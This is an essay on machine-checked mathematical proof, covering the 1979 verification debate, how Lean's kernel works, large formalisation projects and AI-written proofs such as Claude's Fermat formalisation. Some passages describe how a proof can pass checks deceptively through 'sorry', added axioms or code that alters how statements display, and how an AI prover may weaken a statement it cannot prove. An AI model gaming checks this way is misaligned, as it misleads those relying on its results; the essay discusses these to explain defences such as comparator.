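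The story fits today's AI systems better than it fitted the computers of 1976. A language model that reports having checked a 199-page proof is in exactly Simon's position, but one that supplies a Lean file gives others something to test, although they need a program to do so.

People have also reused formal proofs more than De Millo and colleagues expected. They believed that verifications have no necessary connection with one another, so nobody would have a reason to borrow from somebody else's. But Lean's users share a library called Mathlib, where thousands of theorems depend on earlier ones and new work constantly uses them. People also review the library's definitions and argue about the best way to state a result. A community has therefore formed around formal proofs, though its members mostly discuss statements, definitions and methods and leave the individual steps to the machine.

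Writing formal proofs has also become faster. In 2008 Thomas Hales estimated that formalizing one textbook page took about a week. By 2025 Bernstein could report that the computer-checked proofs for four of his own papers had taken him a few weeks per paper, while the rest of the work on the four papers easily added up to a year. The long line counts were misleading, since even a proof of 9,951 lines took only a few weeks. For two other papers, he estimated that he would first need to spend a few months each adding the necessary background to a library. All of this was before AI systems wrote formal proofs in bulk.

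Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built one of the earliest proof-checking systems, predicted in 1991 that referees who receive a checked proof "need not bother about correctness" and can ask whether the paper is interesting and new (quoted by Bernstein). That would save experts a great deal of time, but it would also remove a safeguard, as the Titanic effect predicts. A referee who works through the argument sometimes notices that the theorem is not the one the author meant to prove.

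### Programs that nobody expected to verify

The 1979 paper made the testable prediction that an automatic verifier would always reject real programs, because they are complex and imperfect: "The message will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

That forecast was wrong. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, about a working operating-system core of some 8,700 lines of C. The proof that it meets its specification ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. In October 2026 the effort required fell sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI system, proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*,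 Smith (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines. A person reading one line every second without sleeping would need almost six years to read them.

Nobody will read those proofs, so the prediction about readers was correct. The failed verifications were still useful because some of them revealed real bugs. The result is also narrower than the word "verified" suggests, since security properties rule out only particular kinds of failure, and a library can satisfy all of these properties and still compute the wrong answer.

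The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected to the paper at once, in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. He later called the paper's observations excellent but some of its conclusions wrong. In his view, it compared a sensible engineering approach without verification to a version of verification that only the most naive supporters believed in, though he admitted that there were quite a few of those. Ivan Gavran, a specialist in software correctness, revisited the paper in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026). He notes that programmers understand less of the code when an AI agent writes it, so they need another way to establish that it is correct, and that the same agents make verification quicker.

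The philosopher James Fetzer attacked verification on different grounds in *Program verification* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which makes a physical machine do something. One can prove theorems about an algorithm, but a machine's behavior depends on physical causes, so no proof can guarantee that a chip will not overheat or that the manufacturer built it as the manual describes. Fetzer also rejected the 1979 account of mathematics, because a proof's validity does not depend on how many people believe it.

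Fetzer's article caused a long and bitter dispute. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a refutation of a few lines. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is a logical truth, every program satisfies it and the proof takes one step. This refutes the slogan that verification is impossible, but not Fetzer's narrower claim that verification cannot completely guarantee how a machine performs. It also shows, by accident, that a proof is worth little when every program satisfies the specification.

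Fetzer's point also applies to proof assistants, since they are programs running on physical machines. When Lean accepts a proof, that event is physical evidence that a valid formal proof exists. The evidence can be extremely good. Repeating the check on a second computer nearly eliminates the worry about random hardware faults, which are unlikely to recur, but a mistake in the software's design will recur every time. A human referee's reading is also a physical process, and it is much less repeatable than a computer's check.

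### The argument after OpenAI's release

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), who wrote the 1979 paper with the late Alan Perlis, apply its argument to the OpenAI release in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They describe the 722 manuscripts as pollution and make three objections. First, somebody has to check that the formal definitions capture the intended problem. Second, the checking software may contain mistakes, so it would need its own checker, and so on without end. Third, even a flawless proof is of no use if people cannot learn from it, since a machine's approval conveys only a yes or no.

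Their figure of 162 machine-verified papers is probably a count of problems rather than papers, since it is close to the number of problems with a complete Lean certificate.

Their worry about definitions is well founded, because a formal proof that uses the wrong definition would still pass every check. They illustrate the worry with Euler's formula, which relates the corners, edges and faces of a solid by V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside it gives 4. Euler had assumed a kind of solid that he could not define, and mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to agree on what the theorem should say.

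The endless regress proves less than they suggest. If the possibility of a bug made a machine check worthless, refereeing would be worthless too, since a referee may be tired and a whole community may overlook something. Every check rests on something that nobody has checked, so checks should be judged by how often each kind fails and whether different kinds fail on the same proofs. Lipton himself was more hopeful in *The Future of Mathematics?* (2020), a post on his blog GLL. He and Ken Regan raised the same doubts there about bugs and specifications, but also proposed that anyone who claims to have settled a famous problem such as P versus NP should submit the proof in Lean.

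The objection about usefulness depends on what one wants from mathematics. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, takes almost the opposite view from Thurston. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he values above all the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. An engineer who needs a bound on an error can use a theorem whose proof nobody understands, but a student who hopes to solve the next problem gets much less from it. DeMillo and Lipton propose that an AI company choose one theorem and send someone to explain it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. This would test understanding quite well, but it is a weak test of correctness because a short talk rarely exposes a mistake in a hard lemma.

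### Knowing a theorem at second hand

Nearly everyone who believes a difficult theorem depends on other people. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this dependence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), arguing that a person can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think an expert has that evidence. He thought checking everything oneself would often be less rational, because an amateur's check is less reliable than an expert's word. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) he added that the believer depends on the expert's character as well as competence, since an expert can be dishonest, careless or unaware of his own limits.

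In one of his cases, Louis de Branges's 1984 proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, no single person supplied all the evidence. De Branges needed an inequality that he could not prove. Walter Gautschi tested it by computer and then asked Richard Askey, who recognised it as a consequence of a theorem that he and George Gasper had published in 1976.

A machine check can satisfy Hardwig's condition if the reader has good reason to think the checker is reliable. That reason can come from the checker's design, attempts to fool it and its track record. The submitter's honesty matters less, because a proof assistant that works correctly gives the same verdict on a file no matter who submitted it. A language model that reads prose is a harder case because it may be persuadable or overconfident. A reader has to ask many of the same questions about it that Hardwig asked about human experts.

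Kenny Easwaran proposed a stricter condition, transferability, in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). A proof is transferable if a relevant expert who considers each step would become convinced by the proof alone, without trusting the author. He wanted to explain why mathematicians accept long and difficult proofs, including some with computer calculations, but not proofs that leave a tiny, known chance of error.

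His target was methods like Michael Rabin's test for whether a large number is prime. The program picks a smaller number at random, called a base, and does a quick calculation with it. A prime passes with every base, while a composite number (a product of smaller numbers) passes with at most a quarter of them. If a number passes with ten random bases, it is either prime or a composite that had at most a 1 in 4¹⁰ chance of passing, which is less than one in a million.

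Suppose an author publishes ten bases with which the number 2,047 passes a primality test: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. A reader can confirm every calculation, yet 2,047 is 23 × 89. Every power of two passes because 2¹¹ is 2,048, one more than 2,047. With a less obvious list, the reader could not tell from the text that the author had chosen the bases instead of drawing them at random, so the evidence depends on the author's honesty, however small the test's probability of error.

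A Lean file is transferable in that its reader does not need to trust its author, provided the checker is sound. No clever or dishonest choice of lines can make a sound checker accept a false theorem. This is a considerable advantage when the author is an AI system whose motives and methods are obscure. But an expert who receives millions of lines does not consider each step, and so has to trust the checker instead.

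Informal proofs are less transferable than they look. GLL recounts that in 1995 Buzzard was a student of Richard Taylor, who had helped Andrew Wiles repair the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard told Taylor that the published proof used work by Benedict Gross that was known to be incomplete. Taylor replied that this was all right, because he knew another argument that avoided Gross's work. The theorem was safe, but a reader with only the published papers could not have known why. Hales now includes Fermat's Last Theorem among the theorems with formal proofs. A formal proof with an argument missing would fail the check.

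De Toffoli's *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021) starts from human fallibility. It introduces "simil-proofs", which are shareable arguments that meet the standards of their mathematical community and that some people have accepted after checking all the parts. A simil-proof can contain a mistake that nobody has found. She holds that believing its conclusion is still justified, although a person who believes a false theorem this way does not know it. By this standard, Kempe's readers were justified in 1885, and so was anyone who used Voevodsky's lemma in 1995.

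A formal proof that nobody has read does not fit her definition, because no person has judged its parts, but it can still justify belief the way a good instrument does. Her account is useful because it separates being justified from being right. Readers who accept a Lean proof on good evidence are justified even if someone later finds a bug, much as readers of a carefully refereed paper are.

### An appeal to authority that anyone can repeat

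In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, November 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know the results until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman's argument starts with Descartes, who recommended accepting nothing that one can still doubt. This rule is far too strict for daily life, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can often follow it. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives way only when compelled. Lean can do the sceptic's checking for as long as needed, but it cannot change the reader's own ideas. To see why a straight line meets a circle in at most two points, for example, one can try to picture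 a line that meets it in three. Trying and failing to do this improves one's understanding of the claim, and a reader who relies on a certificate misses that step.

In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the software engineer sunshowers (2026) answered a cruder doubt later that month, a science communicator's joke that nobody could check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone can download the Lean files and run the check, and many people have. A person who accepts that Lean's logic is sound and that the software implements it correctly, and who confirms that the formal statement is the right one, has to accept the theorem, whether or not anybody understands the proof. sunshowers grants that understanding is valuable, and suggests calling such a file a certificate and keeping the word "proof" for an argument that people can follow.

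Rerunning the check removes one authority that readers would otherwise have to trust, the company that announced the result. Journal readers cannot rerun a referee's report, which is normally confidential and which the referee could not repeat exactly. Even readers who never run the check benefit because others can, and a file that failed would soon embarrass whoever published it.

A proof checked in Lean still depends on the people who designed Lean's logic, wrote the checker and approved the definitions. If the checker has a bug that lets a particular false proof through, everyone who runs that version will get the same wrong answer. A hundred reruns therefore give far less assurance than a hundred independent readings would, and a second checker written from scratch by other people adds more than any number of reruns. Friedman's complaint still holds in this weaker form. Most people who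 believe a Lean-checked theorem depend on experts they have never met, as most believers in any hard theorem always have, but the experts now vouch for a piece of software and a few definitions, which they can examine once and use for many proofs.

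## How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a large program, but only a small part of it, the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid. The rest of the software helps people and AI systems write proofs, and most mistakes in it cannot let a false theorem through.

### From script to kernel

The author, whether a person or an AI system, writes any definitions that the theorem needs, then the statement, then a proof script. In Lean, the earlier example about the sum of two odd numbers looks like this:

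```
theorem odd_sum (a b : Nat) :
    (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*(a + b + 1) := by
  omega
```

The first two lines name the theorem and state it for all natural numbers a and b. The script is everything after "by", which here is the single instruction "omega". That is a tactic, a program that searches for a proof, in this case of a simple fact about whole numbers.

Lean first expands the statement, working out, for example, that the plus signs mean addition of natural numbers. It then runs the tactic, which builds a detailed proof from the basic rules of Lean's logic. This proof is usually much longer than the script, and people rarely read it. Finally, the kernel checks that every step of the detailed proof follows a rule and that the steps together prove the statement.

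Lean and Coq do this with a technique from programming languages, which Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, explains for Coq. Many programming languages sort data into types, so a programmer who tries to add 1 to "true" gets an error message. In Lean and Coq a statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If f is such a function and x is a proof of A, applying f to x gives a proof of B:

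```
theorem combine (A B : Prop) (f : A → B) (x : A) : B := f x
```

To check this line, the kernel looks up f and finds that it takes a proof of A. It confirms that x is one, concludes that "f x" proves B, and compares B with the statement. If x proved something else, the kernel would reject the line. A proof of a statement about all numbers is also a function, which takes a number and returns a proof of the statement for that number. Even an enormous proof consists of small pieces like these, one inside another.

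The reader of a formal proof doesn't need to know how the author found it. The equation 2,047 = 23 × 89 is equally easy to confirm whether it came from a good algorithm or a lucky guess. Likewise, if a tactic has a mistake, the kernel normally rejects the proof it produces. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* applies this idea to computer security. A computer receives a program from a stranger, together with a proof that the program is safe to run. The recipient never relies on the software that found the proof, which is often "large and ugly", but it does rely on its own checker, which has to be small, simple and readable. An AI system that writes Lean is in the same position as the stranger.

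### Stored proofs and protected theorems

Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) compares two designs that make this separation possible. One, following de Bruijn, stores the whole detailed proof so that a separate program can check it later. Coq and Lean do this. Sceptics can write the checking program themselves, and then they need to trust only their own work and the logic. However, detailed proofs can fill a computer's memory.

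In 1972, the computer scientist Robin Milner struggled to fit proofs in memory at Stanford, where dozens of researchers shared a computer with little more than a megabyte. For his next system, Edinburgh LCF, he decided to keep theorems and discard their proofs. Paulson quotes a comparison with a lecturer at a small blackboard, who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for later ones.

To make this safe, Milner created a protected data type for theorems. The only objects of this type are axioms and whatever the rules of logic produce from existing theorems. One rule, for example, takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B", and it fails if a program gives it anything else. However complicated a tactic is, it cannot make a theorem in any other way, because the programming language rejects code that would do so. According to the 1979 preface to Edinburgh LCF,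 reproduced in Paulson's *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (2012), this security removes the need to preserve whole proofs.

HOL Light, a proof assistant with this design, has ten basic rules, three axioms and a kernel of a few hundred lines (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*). Users can read the whole kernel in an afternoon or so, but they get no certificate to check elsewhere.

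In practice the two designs are closer than this suggests. Users of HOL Light can record a proof as it runs and replay it in another system. Coq leaves long calculations out of its stored proofs, so a second checker has to repeat them. Neither design rules out a bug in the kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes how, in 2026, both Lean and an independent checker accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

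Paulson would also make proof scripts readable to mathematicians as another safeguard. A reader who follows the intermediate steps may notice a wrong definition because the argument takes an unexpected turn. The kernel cannot detect this because it does not process the script.

### What "sorry" and an extra axiom do

Suppose an author leaves out the final + 1 in the theorem about odd numbers. The statement is now false, since a = b = 0 would give 2 = 0, and the omega tactic fails. But Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs:

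```
theorem wrong_sum (a b : Nat) :
    (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*(a + b) := by
  sorry
```

Lean compiles a theorem that has a placeholder in its proof with a warning, and later theorems can use the result as if the author had proved it. Authors need the placeholder to plan a long argument before filling in the details. The danger is that the warning appears only on the unfinished theorem. According to Lean's reference manual, a theorem that cites an unfinished one still gets the two blue check marks that the editor uses to mark a complete proof.

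An author can also declare the false statement to be an axiom:

```
axiom shortcut (a b : Nat) :
    (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*(a + b)

theorem two_is_zero : 2 = 0 := shortcut 0 0
```

The kernel correctly accepts the last line, because 2 = 0 follows from the axiom, as does every other statement. The command "#print axioms two_is_zero" reveals the axiom by listing everything the theorem assumes, including assumptions in the results it cites. An ordinary theorem depends on at most three standard axioms, one of which is a version of the axiom of choice. Any other name on the list means that the proof relies on something extra, and "sorryAx" means that part of the proof is missing.

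These commands are enough to catch an honest author's mistakes. The manual recommends stronger precautions against "malicious" proofs, and it counts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as such. A Lean script is a program, so it can in principle change how Lean displays or interprets a statement. A tool called comparator is meant for these cases. Someone the reader trusts writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. It then checks that the proof has the same statement and uses only permitted axioms, and runs it through the kernel again.

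### What the large projects found

The four-colour theorem was a natural early test, because readers distrusted the computer's part of the 1976 proof, and a simpler proof from 1995 still relied on a program that nobody could check by reading it. In 2000 Gonthier began verifying part of the 1995 program in Coq. He succeeded but could not be sure that the property he had proved about the program was the one the rest of the argument needed. He decided that the only remedy was to formalise the entire theorem, which he finished doing in 2005. After that, people only had to review the theorem's statement. According to Gonthier's *The Four Colour Theorem*, Coq checks 99.8% of the text.

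The proof of the four colour theorem relies on 633 arrangements of countries, none of which can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. For 137 of them, showing this means checking up to about 20 million cases each. Writing out every case as a chain of logical steps would have been hopeless. Gonthier instead wrote a program that tests an arrangement, and proved that whenever the program returns "true", the arrangement has the required property. The proof assistant Coq can run programs while it checks a proof, so each arrangement needed only a few lines. The work also produced new mathematics, including what Gonthier believed was a new definition of a planar map that does not mention the plane.

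The odd-order theorem was hard for the opposite reason. Its proof draws on many parts of algebra but needs no computer calculation. Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues report in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* that the roughly 250 pages of their two main source books became about 40,000 lines of Coq. Most of the other 110,000 lines cover background that the books assume. The team had to "correct or rephrase a few arguments". Gonthier recalls in Knies's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* that his colleagues thought he had delusions of grandeur when he proposed the project. The project took six years and ended in September 2012.

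The proof of the Kepler conjecture is the best example of one that referees could not fully check. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, the density of the usual pyramid of cannonballs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof consisting of about 300 pages and three sets of computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years, until they were exhausted and quit. They had checked many individual claims and found them essentially correct, but could not certify the whole. The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification.

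Hales had meanwhile begun a formal proof, partly to bypass the referees. He and his collaborators chose a statement that would be easy to read. Take balls of radius 1, so that their centres are at least 2 apart. For every such packing there must be a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres within a distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

A sphere of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives the share of the sphere that the balls fill. This share is at most π/√18 + c/r, and the second term shrinks towards zero as the sphere grows. Balls that stick out of the sphere affect only that second term. The statement does not use volume or density, so a reader does not have to check their formal definitions as well.

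The project finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines. The hardest calculations alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors, and one more serious error in the original proof of a key estimate. The team may have introduced some of the small errors itself, since it largely rewrote the argument as it went along. Because the formal proof follows this different argument, it certifies the theorem but not the 1998 text.

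Even this proof relies on a translation done by hand. The team classified certain networks in Isabelle and did the rest in HOL Light. Someone translated the result of the classification from one language to the other, and the HOL Light proof takes it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. Isabelle did check the classification, so the assumption is far safer than the "shortcut" axiom above, but it could still be wrong if the translator made a mistake.

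The Liquid Tensor Experiment began because Peter Scholze, one of the most admired mathematicians of his generation, had doubts about his own proof. On 5 December 2020 he challenged Lean's users to formalise a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about spaces of measures. Johan Commelin, who led the work, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he had worried he might spend two years on it only to hear, "Wow, we already knew this, Peter proved it". So Scholze agreed to explain publicly why he wanted the check. Commelin's worry fits Voevodsky's complaint about trusted authors, whose readers can be surer of a proof than the author is.

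The Lean community had to build up a considerable amount of algebra before it could even state the theorem. *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2022) reports that the team completed the proof on 14 July 2022, confirming the theorem.

None of these four projects found a false main theorem. The faults that Gonthier's and Hales's teams reported were all repairable, which fits Buzzard's reassuring view of the literature. But four theorems are a small sample. Even if three in ten such theorems were false, a sample of four would contain no false ones about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). People also choose to formalize theorems they already believe, and a project that refuted its theorem would probably lead to a correction to the original paper rather than a celebrated formal proof.

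When a proof assistant rejects a step, it does not show that the theorem is false, and the author has to find out whether a better argument exists. Simpson's counterexample to Kapranov and Voevodsky's result did not locate the error in their proof, but anyone who had tried to formalise the proof would probably have got stuck at the faulty line.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Until 2025 people wrote nearly all large formal proofs by hand. Autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language, then improved quickly. Hales reports that in September 2025 a system built by the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem, with people helping whenever it got stuck, and that in March 2026 the company announced an autoformalised proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. The proof had about 500,000 lines,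 as many as the Kepler proof, and was later pruned to about 200,000.

Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 September. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the new achievement was checking the proof formally. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how dozens of copies of Claude wrote about 13 million lines between 7 and 17 August. At the Kepler project's average pace of about 25,000 lines per work-year, this would have taken 520 work-years. That comparison overstates how much Claude did, because about 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate and roughly a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copied from elsewhere in the project. Even so, experts had expected the job to take years.

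The run used about six billion output tokens (words or parts of words), according to Anthropic. Smaller theorems need far fewer. In another experiment, the company's researchers took three days and three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

In early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded on a platform called Prove2Me, which divides a proof into statements and records how they depend on each other. An agent could prove a statement by assuming the ones it depended on, while other agents worked on those. Before an agent started a proof, others usually checked whether the statement was true, and they found several that were false.

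One of these turned up about an hour and a half before the end. Claude had approved a lemma after cancelling a multiplication from both sides of an equation, and another agent objected that this was not allowed. On a clock face, for example, doubling either 1 or 7 gives 2, so two numbers with the same double need not be equal. The kernel would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, but the agents could have wasted a lot of time looking for one.

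When the last statement had a proof, the Prove2Me platform marked the whole theorem as proved. One agent warned that this was not a complete check, because Prove2Me examines each proof separately. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project, which would have exposed any circular argument. The build confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms and no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), and that the theorem implied Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparator then replayed the proof through Lean's kernel, which accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in another programming language.

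Anthropic also asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, to look at the code. He writes on Xena that he tried to compile the files in a sandbox, because unknown code can in theory delete everything on a computer, but his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

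Anyone may recheck this proof, but few people own a computer that can. By Claude's assessment, a full build takes almost six hours on such a machine. Claude also judged the code unreadable as mathematics. It has no comments, and it proves the major theorems that Wiles used, but only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof therefore lacks Paulson's extra safeguard, a script that people can follow. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean, about a fifth of the proof files needed individual repairs.

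Buzzard thinks the result shows a great deal about what formalisation can now do, though nothing new about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough to build on.

### Four questions for an AI-written proof

In November Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. They are especially important when an AI system wrote the code:

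1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? A person who knows both Lean and the subject usually has to read it, along with any new definitions it uses.
2. Does the code compile? The answer needs only a computer, though sometimes a very large one.
3. Does the code prove that statement? A file can compile and still contain a "sorry" or an extra axiom, or prove a different theorem from the one its author advertises.
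4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? A second kernel by other programmers helps here, unless it has the same bug.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does well on all four questions. Its statement of the theorem fits on one line and matches the one in Mathlib, which people have reviewed, and both Anthropic and Buzzard compiled the code. Comparator dealt with the third question, and nanoda provides good evidence on the fourth. Many papers in OpenAI's October release had not yet been through all these tests when Buzzard wrote, though he had no reason to think any of them would fail.

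## Whether the formal statement says what the paper says

Lean's kernel checks that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. It doesn't process the paper, so it can't check that this statement matches the one in the paper. A mismatch is called a misformalisation, and even a correct proof of a misformalised statement may leave the paper's theorem unproved.

On Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line example in Lean that defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ and 0³ + 5³ = 5³ are counterexamples. Fermat's claim was about positive numbers, so the formal version also needs the conditions a > 0 and b > 0. Lean compiles the faulty definition because it is well formed, even though the statement is false.

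If a misformalisation makes the theorem false, nobody can prove it in a sound kernel, so it cannot lead to a misleading certificate. A misformalisation does more harm when it makes the theorem easier to prove than the author intended.

### Provable statements with the wrong meaning

Every continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1.) *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three plausible Lean versions of this theorem. In the faithful one, the set contains a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. A version that omits "non-empty" is false, because the empty set contains no x. A version that swaps "there is" and "for every" requires only that each y has some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is true of any function, since we can choose x = y, so proving it does not show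 that f attains a maximum.

A theorem can also be vacuously true, which means nothing satisfies its hypotheses. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found a case in CombiBench, a collection of problems for testing AI provers. One problem required N to be the smallest period of a sequence, and the Lean version expressed this by ruling out every smaller number as a period. But zero is smaller, and every sequence has period zero, since a shift by zero changes nothing. No sequence could meet the condition, so Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion, including a false one.

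Lean's arithmetic can also make the formal statement differ from the paper's. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Lean's designers chose default values where ordinary mathematics has none. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. An author who writes a/b assumes that b is not zero. Unless the formal statement includes that condition, it also covers the case b = 0, where it may be false or may be true only because of the default.

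Formal statements made trivial by mistake will be overrepresented among the theorems an AI system proves, because they are easier to prove. Suppose 100 formal statements include 5 that are false by mistake and 5 that are trivial by mistake, and a system can prove 30% of the faithful ones. It will prove 27 of the 90 faithful statements, all 5 trivial ones and none of the false ones. The trivial statements then make up 5 of its 32 proofs, or about 16%, although they were only 5% of the original statements. The effect is worse if the system also writes the statements, because it can weaken one that it fails to prove. The system prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes the line "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem" and explicitly forbids weakening statements in this way.

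### How often the statements are wrong

OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 of these (13%) whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had claimed only that some Lean code went with the paper, so these are gaps in coverage, not mistranslations. Nobody has systematically compared the other 250 or so statements with their papers, so the rate of mistranslation in the release is unknown.

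A smaller project better shows how hard the task is for careful people. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes AnnalsChallenge, a set of 50 main theorems from this leading journal. The team, which includes Buzzard, wrote the Lean statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. They then used two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, to look for errors. The models found nothing of mathematical significance in 32 cases and mistakes in the formalisation in 11. People who knew both Lean and the mathematics had therefore wrongly approved 22% of the statements.

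In the other 7 cases the published theorem itself lacked a hypothesis and was false as printed. Nearly all of these slips were trivial. For example, a theorem by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao needs a certain set to be non-empty, and a theorem by Bhargava about polynomials of degree n fails for n = 2. No specialist would be misled, but a formal statement that copied the printed one exactly would be impossible to prove.

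The team corrected all the mistakes before releasing the statements, and nobody has reported another since. By 2 October, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50. The proofs show that those 40 statements are true, but any of them could still be weaker than the published theorem. The sample also favours easy cases. The team had graded all 207 eligible papers by how hard their theorems would be to state formally, and 36 of the 50 came from the easiest of five grades.

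Google DeepMind maintains a larger collection, FormalConjectures, which contains open and solved problems in Lean. Browning and colleagues report that by 2 October it had 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes of misformalisations, or about 14 fixes per 100 statements. This is not quite an error rate, since one statement may need several fixes and others may still be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the maintainers' paper, counts 291 fixed cases and 7,559 statements, or about 4 per 100, but those statements include thousands of simple tests and supporting results. Most of the problems in the collection have no formal proof, so proofs have not yet ruled out the false versions.

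*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalisations by where they arise. The translation may be wrong even though the informal text is explicit, the text may omit something that experts take for granted, or the text itself may be mistaken. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k−2)th power of any prime. Attempts to formalise it showed that the question needed extra conditions, one of which excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by one such power. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a benchmark for translating graduate-level mathematics into Lean, lists 18 source statements that are false as written, lack necessary context or use an undefined term. A faithful translation would keep these faults, so the translator has to choose between what the author wrote and what the author presumably meant.

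### Definitions that nobody has read

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers, but many modern theorems need far more definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. Buzzard found that the file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. He had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

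Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a mistaken definition had replaced one sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false. A sound kernel would then reject every proof. But this reasoning covers only mistakes that leave a group off the list. If a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a proof would not reveal the mistake.

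A conjecture that has only a formal statement offers no such reassurance. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Until someone proves or refutes the conjecture, the only evidence that those lines are correct comes from reading and testing them.

### A faithful statement and a faithful proof

A formal proof can establish exactly the right theorem without following the argument in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a wrong proof, factorising p as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserting that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is non-negative when x ≥ −1 because a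 square is never negative and x + 1 is at least 0.

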